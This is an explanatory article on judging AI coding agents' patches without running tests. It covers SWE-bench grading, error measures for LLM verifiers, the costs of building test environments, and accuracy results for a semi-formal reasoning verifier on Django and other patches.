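# Checking generated code patches without running tests: costs, accuracy and limits of LLM verifiers

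## What does it mean to check a patch without running tests?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to search files, edit them and run commands until it has a change to propose. That change is a patch, a set of edits to a repository, which is the collection of files that makes up a software project. Developers of coding agents need to know which patches are right to compare and train agents, and they usually find out by running the project's tests. An execution-free verifier is any method that judges a patch without running the repository's code or its tests. Most recent ones are language models. Whether they can replace tests depends on what a test run establishes and on which mistakes the verifier makes in predicting its result.

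### One issue, from report to grade

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a function that prints dates from a pattern, where "y" stands for the last two digits of the year. In 2020 a contributor named Sam reported in *dateformat.y() doesn't support years < 1000* that the function printed the year 123 as "3", while Python's own date library and the language PHP both print "23". The maintainers accepted the report, asked for tests and merged a fix.

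Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned 2,294 histories of this kind, from 12 Python projects, into the graded exercises of *SWE-bench*. The Django one is named django-13670. Each exercise starts from a merged pull request, a change that the maintainers reviewed and accepted. A script splits the change by file path. Edits to test files become the test patch, and everything else becomes the gold patch, the known correct answer. The researchers then ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch and recorded two lists. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and are used to catch fixes that break something else. The median exercise has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

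The agent receives the issue text and the code, but not the new tests. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, show two patches for the Django issue, each of which replaces a single line:

- `return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` pads the year to four digits and keeps the last two.
- `return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)` takes the remainder after division by 100 and pads it to two digits.

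Only the remainder patch turns the year 476 into "76", though on a quick reading both appear to. The file that contains this line also defines its own `format` function, which Python finds before the built-in one. Django's `format` expects a date, so it raises an error when it receives a number. The `format` patch therefore fails the test `test_year_before_1000`, and the remainder patch passes it. Since the error does not depend on the year, the `format` patch also breaks two-digit years for modern dates, and any existing test that prints one would now fail too.

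To grade a patch, SWE-bench's grading program restores the repository to its state before the fix, activates an environment with the right Python version and dependencies, installs the project, applies the test patch and then applies the agent's patch. If the agent's patch does not apply cleanly, the program tries to repair its formatting. It then runs the test files and reads the log. The patch resolves the issue only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test appears in the log as passed; a missing test counts as a failure. Jimenez and colleagues name the different kinds of failure, such as "Breaking Resolved" for a patch that fixes the issue but breaks older behaviour, but all of them score zero. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) still gives essentially the same rule.

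This single bit has two main uses beyond ranking agents. One is reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, write the test-based reward as 1 if the tests pass with the patch in place and 0 otherwise. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), collects a group of rollouts, that is, complete attempts at the same issue, and compares each with the others:

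advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. Training then shifts the policy (the model in training) toward the two passing rollouts. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. An execution-free verifier would supply the reward in place of the tests. If it wrongly accepted one of the six failing patches, that patch and the two working ones would each receive an advantage of +1.29.

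The other use is best-of-k selection, which involves no training. The agent makes k attempts, a verifier scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. With the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B as the agent, picking an attempt at random resolved 39.6% of issues. Picking with the real tests resolved 65.6%, the most any verifier could achieve on those attempts.

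### Equivalence modulo tests

A verifier that has the gold patch can treat grading as a comparison between two programs. Under the strictest standard, the candidate and the gold patch must behave alike on every possible input, and no algorithm can decide this in general. For any program P, one can write two versions of a function, one that returns 0 immediately and one that runs P and then returns 0. The two behave alike exactly when P halts, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which Ugare and Chandra cite, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

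Because of undecidability, no method can be right about every pair of programs, but a method can still be right about a particular pair, as the Django patches show. Patches in real repositories are also hard to check because nobody has written down what the code should do on every input. Developers rely on unstated assumptions, such as that a year is a positive whole number, so two patches that differ only on negative years may both be good fixes.

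Ugare and Chandra therefore use a narrower relation. Two patches are *equivalent modulo tests* if and only if they get the same pass or fail result on every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. The suite is finite and anyone with a working environment can run it, so every prediction can be checked. The gold patch passes all these tests by construction, so a candidate is equivalent to it exactly when the candidate passes them all too, which is how SWE-bench grades patches. Two broken patches that fail the same tests are also equivalent to each other, so equivalence alone doesn't show that a patch is good.

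Two patches can agree on a test suite and still behave differently on other inputs. For example, the only new test for the Django issue might have used the year 476. A patch that returned "76" for that year and left the old code in place for all others would then be equivalent to the gold patch modulo that suite, but the year 123 from the original report would still come out as "3". Because test suites have gaps like this and other flaws, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) treats test results as a reference standard rather than ground truth. In most of this literature, a "correct" patch is only one that passes the listed tests.

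### What the verifier sees

The error in the Django case arises because the file defines its own `format`, a fact neither replacement line shows. A verifier can catch the error only if its inputs include that definition or the model remembers Django's source code. Sorting verifiers by their inputs therefore reveals a good deal about which errors they can find.

- Text similarity to the gold patch: Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, rewarded a model with the textual similarity between its patch and the gold patch, from 0 to 1, and with −1 for a badly formatted answer, while *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also tried a language model's rating of how similar the two patches are in meaning.
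- The issue and the patch only: Li asked language models for a verdict on the strength of the issue text and the proposed edits, without the rest of the repository.
- The agent's whole attempt: Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that reads every step the agent took, with the output of its tools, and then the final patch.
- A checklist written after reading the repository: Raghavendra and colleagues had one agent explore the code and write criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and a language model then scored each patch by the weighted share of criteria it met.
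- The gold patch, the tests and the repository together: Ugare and Chandra gave a model all three to read, and compared free-form argument with a stricter prompt template that they call semi-formal reasoning.

Some designs fall between these. Zeng and colleagues' verifier is given the issue, the gold patch and read-only access to the repository, but not the tests that decide the grade.

Papers also differ in how strictly they define "without execution". In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), the verifier may not invoke any interpreter, compiler or test runner. Ugare and Chandra let their verifier run small stand-alone Python scripts to check how the language behaves, but it could not run the project's own code, and they had not installed the project's dependencies. Raghavendra and colleagues produced their checklists inside the benchmark's sandbox, an isolated environment with the dependencies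 installed, so only their scoring step would work on a repository that nobody has managed to build.

A verifier may answer yes or no, or give a number. Shum and colleagues get a number from a yes-or-no question. Their model computes log-probabilities for the two answers, l(yes) and l(no), and the score is exp(l(yes)) / (exp(l(yes)) + exp(l(no))), which lies between 0 and 1. A cut-off can then convert the score back into a yes or no.

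### Measuring the errors

An invented example can define the usual measures. A verifier scores 100 patches, 40 of which are correct, and for simplicity it gives only three different scores.

| Score | Correct patches | Incorrect patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 28 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 48 |

Applying two cut-offs to these scores gives two verifiers. The lenient one accepts every patch that scores 0.70 or more, and the strict one accepts only patches that score 0.95.

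| Measure | Definition | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right verdicts / all verdicts | 85/100 = 85% | 85/100 = 85% |
| False acceptance rate | incorrect patches accepted / all incorrect patches | 12/60 = 20% | 3/60 = 5% |
| False rejection rate | correct patches rejected / all correct patches | 3/40 = 7.5% | 12/40 = 30% |
| Precision | correct patches accepted / all patches accepted | 37/49 = 76% | 28/31 = 90% |
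| Youden index | acceptance rate on correct patches − acceptance rate on incorrect ones | 0.925 − 0.20 = 0.725 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 |

The two verifiers have the same accuracy but make opposite errors, so a developer cannot tell from accuracy alone which one they have. Used as a reward, the lenient verifier would reward one in five broken patches. The strict one would rarely reward a broken patch, but it would also give no reward to nearly a third of the working patches.

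The Youden index measures how far a verdict depends on the patch being correct. It is zero for a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, whatever accuracy such a verifier happens to reach. It also links the success rate a verifier reports to the true one. In the notation of Li, with p for the true share of correct patches and J for the Youden index, the share that the verifier accepts is

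q = false acceptance rate + J × p

This gives 0.20 + 0.725 × 0.40 = 0.49 for the lenient verifier and 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.31 for the strict one. Both results are nine points off the agent's true success rate of 40%, with the lenient verifier's too high and the strict verifier's too low.

AUC and calibration error evaluate the scores without a cut-off. AUC is the probability that a random correct patch scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The correct patch scores higher in 2,028 of them and the scores are equal in 309, so the AUC is (2,028 + 154.5) / 2,400, or about 0.91. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

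Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely the scores match the actual probability that a patch is correct. Patches are grouped by score, usually into ten equal bins, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean score and its actual share of correct patches, weighted by bin size. Of the 31 patches that scored 0.95, 90% are correct, a gap of about 0.05. The 18 that scored 0.70 are correct half the time, a gap of 0.20. The 51 that scored 0.20 are correct 6% of the time, a gap of about 0.14. The weighted average is 0.12. Changing the three scores to 0.90, 0.50 and 0.06 would bring ECE almost to zero without changing the AUC, because the patches would stay in the same order. This would affect a training run that uses the raw score as its reward, but not best-of-k selection, which needs only the order.

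Accuracy and precision also depend on the share of correct patches in the test set, so published figures may not hold for a different mix. Ugare and Chandra tested their verifier against gold patches on 100 correct and 100 incorrect candidates, and Zeng and colleagues also used a balanced set. An agent training on hard tasks may produce correct patches far less than half the time. If only one patch in ten were correct and both invented verifiers kept their error rates, the lenient one's precision would fall from 76% to 34% and the strict one's from 90% to 61%. Their accuracies, which were equal before, would be 81% and 92.5%, while a verifier that rejected every patch would reach 90%.

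## What does running tests cost in training, and what would a verifier cost instead?

Ugare and Chandra expect execution-free verification to provide "much cheaper feedback for training pipelines", because developers would no longer need to set up an environment for every repository. Test-based verification has a one-off cost for building the environment and a recurring cost for running tests in it. Each test run costs a fraction of a cent, while published figures for building an environment range from cents to about $20. Whether a verifier saves money therefore depends mainly on how many attempts share an environment and whether the agent needs that environment while it works.

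### Building environments

Running a project's tests requires installing the right language version, the libraries the project used at the time and any system packages, then finding the test command. Developers now give this job to agents, which write an installation script, run it, read the errors and try again. The result is a Docker image, a saved file system from which a machine can start any number of identical containers.

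*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building 45,320 environments for Python tasks on 64 machines cost $891,000, or $19.66 each. GPUs account for $865,000 of this, presumably for running DeepSeek-v3.2, the language model used by the agents that built the environments, since the specification of the 64 machines lists no GPUs. Storage cost $13,000, processor time $7,000, and the network and the image registry $3,000 each. The estimate assumes a ten-day run, but the paper also says that construction took about two weeks, so the true cost may be up to 40% higher.

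Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, spent far less. Their agent worked out how to install each repository once, and they reused that recipe for all of the repository's tasks. The 21,692 agent runs cost about $0.087 each, or about $1,900 in total. They then built an image for each of 583,809 candidate tasks and kept 32,079 of the tasks. Each build took 2.71 minutes on average, or about 26,400 machine-hours in total.

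Those hours can be priced by assuming the processor rate in Fu and colleagues' budget, which was $7,000 for 15,360 machine-hours. Each machine has room for five to eight of their containers, so a container-hour costs 6 to 9 cents. At 10 cents, rounding up, the builds for *SWE-rebench V2* would cost $2,640. Adding the agent runs brings the total to about 14 cents per task kept, excluding the test runs that validated each task.

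The two projects differ by a factor of 140, largely because they shared different amounts of setup work between tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues made one installation attempt per repository and kept about nine tasks from each repository where it succeeded. Fu and colleagues had agents revise the installation file and test script separately for each task, and ended with fewer than four tasks per repository. A developer who wants more varied tasks will be able to share less of this work between them.

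Both averages already include the cost of failed builds, which are common. Only about 20% of the repositories in *SWE-rebench V2* worked after the single attempt. In a trial on 103 repositories, the best configuration's success rate rose from 27% with one attempt to 63% with ten. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used a simple fixed procedure and obtained 3,846 working environments from about 6,380 tasks, or 60%. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a 75.9% success rate on about a million pull requests, using a model trained for the job. On its 320-task benchmark, the same model succeeded on 85% of Python tasks but only 57.5% of C and C++ tasks.

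Part of the gap between 27% and 76% comes from different standards for success. In the 103-repository trial, a build counted as successful only if it reproduced exactly the fail-to-pass tests found with a manual installation. Chen and colleagues accepted any script that ran the code, failed before the fix and passed after it, even if the agent had written the test itself.

A working environment may still be useless for training if the agent always or never solves its task. Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 on having an agent attempt the tasks to measure their difficulty, and ended with roughly 9,000 environments they considered good enough. The whole project cost about $1.47 million, or $163 per environment kept. With a verifier, a developer would still need these attempts, but could discard unsuitable tasks before paying to build their environments, provided the agent could make the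 attempts without them.

### Storing images and starting containers

Storage needs also depend on whether tasks share images. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several public collections. SWE-Gym, with one image per task, takes 6 terabytes for 2,400 tasks, or 2.5 gigabytes each. SWE-smith lets many tasks share an image and fits 50,000 tasks into 295 gigabytes, or under 6 megabytes each. Yuan and colleagues reduced SWE-smith to 13.5 gigabytes by replacing containers with isolated directories and compressed Python environments. Storage is inexpensive in any case. In the bill from Fu and colleagues, storage and the registry together cost 35 cents per environment.

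Fetching the images also takes time, bandwidth and disk space, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model's developers start containers before the whole image has arrived. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that creates containers for training runs at Amazon. In one set of measurements, the median container took 17.4 seconds to create if the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy.

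Yuan and colleagues measured a much longer delay. When 128 containers started together on a 32-core server, preparation took about 90 seconds, a quarter of the average rollout. Their directory-based replacement cut this to 24 seconds. However, their agents had at most 300 seconds to work, and start-up takes a smaller share of the rollout when agents work longer.

### Test time and idle accelerators

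Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, timed 3,699 rollouts from a training run at Huawei.

| Stage | Mean (s) | Median (s) | 99th percentile (s) | Share of mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the sandbox | 21.6 | 7.7 | 275.2 | 2.3% |
| Starting the agent | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 0.5% |
| Agent at work | 840.5 | 708.4 | 2,801.1 | 91.3% |
| Final tests | 35.9 | 4.1 | 928.5 | 3.9% |
| Scheduling, clean-up and other | 20.3 | 8.1 | 965.5 | 2.2% |

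Half of the test runs finished in about four seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. Yuan and colleagues found that tests took a similar share of rollout time, about 15 seconds out of about 350.

A slow rollout can also leave expensive hardware idle, because the accelerators that update the model have to wait for finished, graded rollouts. Du and colleagues' trainer spent 41% of its time waiting with one agent program and 66% with another. In three of Amazon's production campaigns, the figure was 65–78%. Tests cause only part of this wait. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 training steps and identified the rollout that ended each wait. Running the tests took 8–11% of step time when each patch was checked with one test suite, and 38% with two. Getting a fresh container for the tests took another 4.5–6.8%.

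Shortening such delays may not speed up training, because other rollouts continue in the meantime. Yan and colleagues kept test containers ready in advance, which cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. Over three pairs of training runs, steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. The experiment was too small to show whether training became faster.

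A verifier that explores the repository would add its own delays. Du and colleagues' agent took 47 steps per rollout early in training and 83 late in training, which works out to roughly 10 to 18 seconds per step. Ugare and Chandra's verifier took an average of 38 steps for the semi-formal check, which at that pace would last between 6 and 11 minutes, compared with an average of 36 seconds for the tests. The verifier would also occupy accelerators, whereas tests run on ordinary processors, and Amazon's sandboxes used only about a tenth of the processor capacity they had reserved.

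Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in the same training runs. This covers the containers the agents work in as well as those that run the final tests, so even a free verifier could save only a few percent of the running costs. The estimate leaves out engineers' time, and saving that time may be the stronger reason for a small team to use a verifier. They document 41 operational problems with their service, and in one campaign only 69.5% of recorded starts obtained a container.

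### The price of a verdict

Badertdinov and colleagues used an agent to install repositories, and its cost can be used to estimate that of a verifier that also works in steps. For each repository, the agent took about 25 steps, read 214,000 tokens and wrote 966. This cost $0.087, or about $0.40 per million tokens, at what they call representative commercial prices.

Most of those 214,000 tokens are repetition, since the model reads the whole transcript again before each step. If the first prompt has *a* tokens and every step adds *g*, then *k* steps read

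*k* × *a* + *g* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens.

The cost of a longer check therefore grows faster than its number of steps. Scaling the installation agent's bill to 38 steps gives 13 cents if the first prompt accounts for most of the cost and 21 cents if the added text does. The midpoint, 17 cents, will serve as the price of a semi-formal check. The true price could be higher, because a written proof needs far more than 966 output tokens, or lower, because many providers discount text the model has already read. With a model that costs ten times as much per token, the price would be $1.70.

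A single call that contains the issue and both patches is much cheaper. If it uses 10,000 tokens in total, it costs 0.4 cents.

A reward model outputs a single token, but it first has to read the agent's whole attempt. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, the mean response length grew from 43,500 tokens to 90,900. At $0.40 per million tokens, reading an average attempt would cost 1.7 cents at the start of that run and 3.6 cents at the end. A small model should cost less per token, but the cost per attempt would still double as the attempts got longer.

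By comparison, starting a sandbox and running the tests took Du and colleagues 57.5 seconds on average, which costs 0.16 cents at 10 cents per container-hour. The single call costs 2.5 times as much, and the semi-formal check about 100 times as much. Even a test suite that runs for 15 minutes costs 2.6 cents. Once the environment exists, running the tests is usually the cheapest way to check a patch.

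### When a verifier breaks even

Any saving has to come from builds that the developer avoids. Let *B* be the cost of one build attempt, *s* the share of attempts that succeed, *n* the number of rollouts judged in each environment and *r* the cost of a test run. A test-based verdict then costs

*B* / (*s* × *n*) + *r*.

If a verifier charges *v* per verdict and *v* is greater than *r*, the verifier is cheaper only as long as

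*n* < *B* / (*s* × (*v* − *r*)).

The averages of $19.66 and $0.14 per successful build already include the cost of failed builds, so we can use either one as *B*/*s*. When *r* is 0.16 cents, the limits are as follows.

| Verifier | Price per verdict | Break-even with a $19.66 environment | Break-even with a $0.14 environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | $0.004 | about 8,200 rollouts | about 58 rollouts |
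| Reward model, long attempts | $0.036 | about 570 rollouts | about 4 rollouts |
| Semi-formal check | $0.17 | about 117 rollouts | tests cheaper from the first rollout |
| Semi-formal check, tenfold token price | $1.70 | about 12 rollouts | tests cheaper from the first rollout |

Du and colleagues trained on 2,699 tasks for three epochs with eight rollouts per task, so each environment served 24 rollouts. At $19.66 per environment, building and testing for such a run would cost about $53,000. Semi-formal checks would cost $11,000, or $110,000 at ten times the token price. If each environment cost 14 cents, the same tests would cost about $480.

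Du and colleagues did not have to build most of this, because they took their tasks from the collection that Fu and colleagues had released. For a developer who does the same, *B* is close to zero, and every verifier in the table costs more than running tests. Released environments still need checking. Yan and colleagues confirm for each task that the gold patch passes and an empty patch fails, which takes 0.06 to 0.14 container-hours and costs about a cent.

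Reusing an image across many rollouts makes its build cost per rollout negligible. Amazon's training runs used 24 to 88 images each and created about 26,000 sandboxes on average. If every rollout needed one sandbox for the agent and one for the tests, each image served roughly 150 to 540 rollouts. With that much reuse, running tests is cheaper than a semi-formal check, even with the expensive environments.

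The case for a verifier is stronger when a developer has many repositories and judges only a few rollouts in each, and strongest when a repository won't build at all. Of the 583,809 candidate tasks in *SWE-rebench V2*, only 41,349 had both a working environment and a fail-to-pass test. A verifier could make some of the other 540,000 or so usable, which would add training data more than reduce costs. But nobody has confirmed by running the code that the gold patches in those tasks fix anything, or that their tests detect the bug.

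### Removing the tests or removing the environment

The break-even calculation assumes that a developer who stops running tests can also do without the environment. Most coding agents need the environment long before they submit a patch, because they run the project's code to reproduce the bug and try out their changes. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates searching, reading and editing files, which require only a copy of the repository and a terminal, from running the project's programs or tests, which requires installed dependencies and therefore a successful build.

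At Amazon, the agent works in one container, and a second container from the same image runs the final tests. A verifier would replace the second container, but the agent would still need the image. The developer would therefore save only 0.16 cents per rollout, however expensive the image was to build, and every verifier in the table costs more than that per verdict. Training with SWE-RM, the reward model from Shum and colleagues, also relied on containers during the rollouts and on some executed tests for the reward, according to Sun and colleagues.

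Keeping the environment also means keeping the delay on every command. *Orchard* (2026) reports that an average command took 0.28 seconds on the framework's own sandbox service and 2.05 seconds on Modal, a commercial one. Over 83 steps with one command each, the commands would take 23 seconds in total on the first service and almost three minutes on Modal, which is several times as long as the average test run.

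To remove the environment altogether, a developer must either stop the agent from running the project's code or simulate the output. Sun and colleagues trained language models to simulate what each command would print. The same agent model resolved 68.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with real containers and 60.2% with the best simulator.

Simulating commands also costs money. Suppose that 30 of an agent's commands run code and that the simulator reads 10,000 tokens for each. At $0.40 per million tokens, this adds 12 cents per rollout. A real container costs 2.6 cents for the 920 seconds that an average rollout took in Du and colleagues' run, including the final tests. Simulating the commands and replacing the tests with a semi-formal check would cost about 29 cents per rollout, which would lower the break-even point for a $19.66 environment from 117 rollouts to about 75.

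Trained verifiers depend on builds in another way, because they learn from examples whose outcome is known. Sun and colleagues ran agents in real containers, executed the tests and used the results as labels for their reward model. They used three public collections with about 13,500 tasks, then assembled 16,600 new tasks without building environments for them. At $19.66 per environment, building all the public ones would have cost $265,000, and building the new ones $326,000. A developer who had to build the public environments first would have saved less than a fifth of the cost of building the new ones. The saving grows with each additional task on which the reward model can be trusted, and it is much larger for developers who can use existing containers.

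A verifier that works from a prompt alone, such as Ugare and Chandra's, needs no training labels, but its developer still has to run some tests to measure how often it is wrong. Checking it on 200 patches, as Ugare and Chandra did, would cost about $3,900 even if each patch required a new environment at the higher price.

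## How does a reasoning verifier compare a patch with the gold patch, and how often is it right?

A reasoning verifier reads code and writes out its reasoning about what the code would do. Ugare and Chandra, two researchers at Meta, gave one the gold patch and the tests to read, and its verdicts matched the real test results for 93% of 200 patches. Whether this accuracy is good enough for a training reward depends partly on how many of the other 7% were broken patches that the verifier accepted. They don't report that number, but it can be calculated for a harder set of patches they also tested.

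### What the verifier can read and run

Ugare and Chandra built their verifier on a minimal version of SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model work through a command line. The model receives two patches and a copy of the repository that includes the new tests. It can take up to 100 steps to search and read files before it answers, but it cannot run the project's code. It also has no access to Git, because a repository's commit history can include the maintainers' own fix.

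The paper compares two prompts. The free-form prompt, which it calls standard reasoning, asks whether the patches are equivalent and lets the model explain its reasoning in any format before answering yes or no. This allows the model to make claims it has not checked. For example, it may notice that one patch changes extra files and assume that no test depends on them. In the exercise django-13195, one of the patches left out a change to Django's session middleware, the code that loads and saves each visitor's session. The verifier missed the consequence with the free-form prompt, but with the semi-formal prompt it found tests for sessions and correctly predicted that this patch would fail them.

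### The semi-formal template

The semi-formal prompt contains a form, and the model has to fill in each field with evidence from the repository. The fields come in this order:

1. The definitions set out equivalence modulo tests and limit the relevant tests to the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists.
2. The premises describe which files each patch changes, how it changes them and what behaviour the tests check.
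3. For each fail-to-pass test, the model predicts a pass or a fail with each patch, traces the code that leads to that result, and marks the two outcomes as the same or different. It does this for pass-to-pass tests only if the patches could affect them differently.
4. The model lists edge cases, but only those that the existing tests exercise, with the output of each patch.
5. To answer "not equivalent", the model must name a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To answer "equivalent", it must explain why no such test exists.
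6. The conclusion lists the predicted results, applies the definition and answers yes or no.

The form makes the model write down its evidence before its verdict, but nothing checks that evidence, so the model can enter a false trace. Ugare and Chandra call the completed form a certificate. They expect people to find it easier to check than a full log of the agent's steps, but acknowledge that, unlike a formal proof, it can't be checked automatically. They scored only the final answers because assessing each argument would require an expert, so some of the correct verdicts may rest on faulty arguments.

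Judging two patches equivalent also takes more work than showing that they differ, because the judgement covers the whole test suite, while a single failing test is enough to prove a difference. To reduce this work, the template lets the model skip pass-to-pass tests that it considers unaffected, but nothing checks that judgement about what the patches do.

### How the template exposes the error in the Django patch

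In django-13670, the exercise about two-digit years, the patch that returns `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` fails because Django's own `format` function hides Python's built-in one. The free-form verifier assumed that the line called the built-in function, so it got "76" from both patches for the year 476 and concluded that they were equivalent.

With the semi-formal prompt, the verifier had to predict the result of the test `test_year_before_1000` for each patch and trace the calls behind it. It searched the file for a definition of `format`, found Django's function at line 340 and followed the call from there:

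1. Django's function creates a `DateFormat` object from its first argument, here the number 476, and passes the pattern "04d" to that object's own `format` method.
2. In Django's date patterns, "d" stands for the day of the month, so the method tries to read the `day` attribute of 476.
3. An integer has no such attribute. Python raises an `AttributeError`, and the test fails.

The verifier now had a test that fails with this patch and passes with the remainder patch, and it correctly answered that the two patches were not equivalent.

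The published transcript does not quite match the published template. The transcript has sections on method definitions and the framework's behaviour that the template lacks. Ugare and Chandra also describe fields for confidence levels and alternative hypotheses that are missing from the template. They may have used a longer prompt in some runs, so anyone repeating the work with the published template may get different results.

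### Results on 170 hard pairs

Most pairs of patches are easy to tell apart, so Ugare and Chandra built a set of harder ones from a public collection of patches that various agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, along with the test results. Each non-equivalent pair has one patch that resolved the issue and one that did not. A language model had to rate the two patches' similarity at 7 or more out of 10, and their text similarity had to be above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each equivalent pair, both patches pass all the tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then judged the 170 pairs with each prompt.

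The table shows the paper's results, followed by three rows derived from them. The paper does not give the number of pairs in each class, but the percentages fit 70 non-equivalent and 100 equivalent pairs. Those counts also yield the 19 errors reported for the semi-formal prompt.

| Measure | Free-form | Semi-formal |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
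| Accuracy on equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Average steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |
| False "equivalent" verdicts (derived) | 15 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
| False "different" verdicts (derived) | 22 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Youden index (derived) | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The template cut false "different" verdicts from 22 to 7, but false "equivalent" verdicts by only three. The drop of three could easily be chance, because a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25 even if the template corrected three verdicts and introduced no new errors, and a higher p-value if it introduced any. The drop from 22 to 7 is much more convincing, with a p-value below 0.01 regardless of how the two prompts' errors overlap.

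The template's wording may explain why the gain is so lopsided. A free-form verifier can call two patches different because they diverge on an input that no test uses. The template rules this out by restricting edge cases to those in the tests and requiring a specific test as a counterexample. It has no equally strong safeguard against a false "equivalent" verdict, which can result from overlooking a single path. Ugare and Chandra attribute about half of the 19 errors to such missed differences, while the derived count is 12, or nearly two-thirds. They found that the verifier had usually failed to trace all the relevant code or had missed some of a test's assertions.

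If the verdicts were used as a training reward, with the passing patch in each non-equivalent pair as the gold patch and the other as the agent's, the semi-formal verifier would reward 17% of the broken patches and the free-form one 21%. The semi-formal verifier would also reward 93% of the correct patches, compared with 78% for the free-form one. The template would therefore help mainly by rewarding more correct patches, and would reject only slightly more broken ones. The share of broken patches rewarded should be lower in an ordinary mix, since these were selected for their resemblance to working ones.

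*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026), a paper on comparing programs without running them, argues that the rate of false "equivalent" verdicts is a more meaningful target than raw accuracy. It says that asking a model directly whether two programs are equivalent is a weak test, because the model may be swayed by surface similarity, overlook a function far from the change or assume how a library behaves. It also warns that a model that considers both programs together may explain away their differences. Its proposed method shows the model only limited portions of the code at a time and makes it cite specific places in the code and the relations between them.

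Some of the improvement may come from reading more code rather than from the template's structure. Both prompts allowed 100 steps, but the free-form verifier stopped after about 10 on average and the semi-formal one after about 28. Ugare and Chandra report no run in which the free-form verifier had to read for equally long, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed. Such a run would show whether a shorter prompt could do the same job.

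### Results on 200 agent patches

The other patch experiment compares each agent patch with the gold patch, which is closer to what a training run would need. Ugare and Chandra used patches from Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They randomly selected 100 patches that passed the tests and 100 that failed, without filtering for difficulty. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which adds stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, lists a success rate of 77.4% (387 of 500 issues) for this agent and model under the original tests. If the patches came from the same run, the 100 failing ones were nearly all of its 113 failures.

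| Method | Information available | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Single call with files | The same, plus the full text of the modified files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent, free-form | Issue, both patches, repository and tests | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent, semi-formal | Issue, both patches, repository and tests | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The baseline without a language model was `difflib`, Python's standard text-comparison module. It finds matching stretches in two texts and divides twice the combined length of those stretches by the total length of both texts. Calling patches equivalent when this ratio was above 0.4 gave an accuracy of 73%. That cut-off was chosen because it worked best on the same 200 patches, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

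The Django patches show that text similarity is a poor guide to whether two patches are equivalent. Their replacement lines have 41 and 38 characters, and `difflib` matches 25 of them, giving a ratio of 2 × 25 / 79, or 0.63. At a cut-off of 0.4, the broken line would count as equivalent to the working one. *Nemotron-Cascade* replaced this kind of ratio with the probability that a language model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the two patches were similar in meaning. This method is closer to the single calls in the table, which were 80–87.5% accurate.

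Ugare and Chandra say the single-call results confirm that many verdicts require code from outside the patch. However, access to that code did not help Opus until they added the template. Exploring the repository with the free-form prompt, Opus got 174 verdicts right, one fewer than in a single call with the modified files. Sonnet gained five correct verdicts from exploring. Adding the template gave Sonnet 14 more correct verdicts and Opus 12 more, but raised the average number of steps from about 20 to 43 for Sonnet and 38 for Opus. The experiment did not test the template in a single call, so it does not show how much the template helps without exploration.

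Opus gave 186 correct verdicts out of 200, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 96%. Sonnet gave 183, or 91.5%, which is well within that interval. The results therefore give little reason to pay for the larger model when the template is used.

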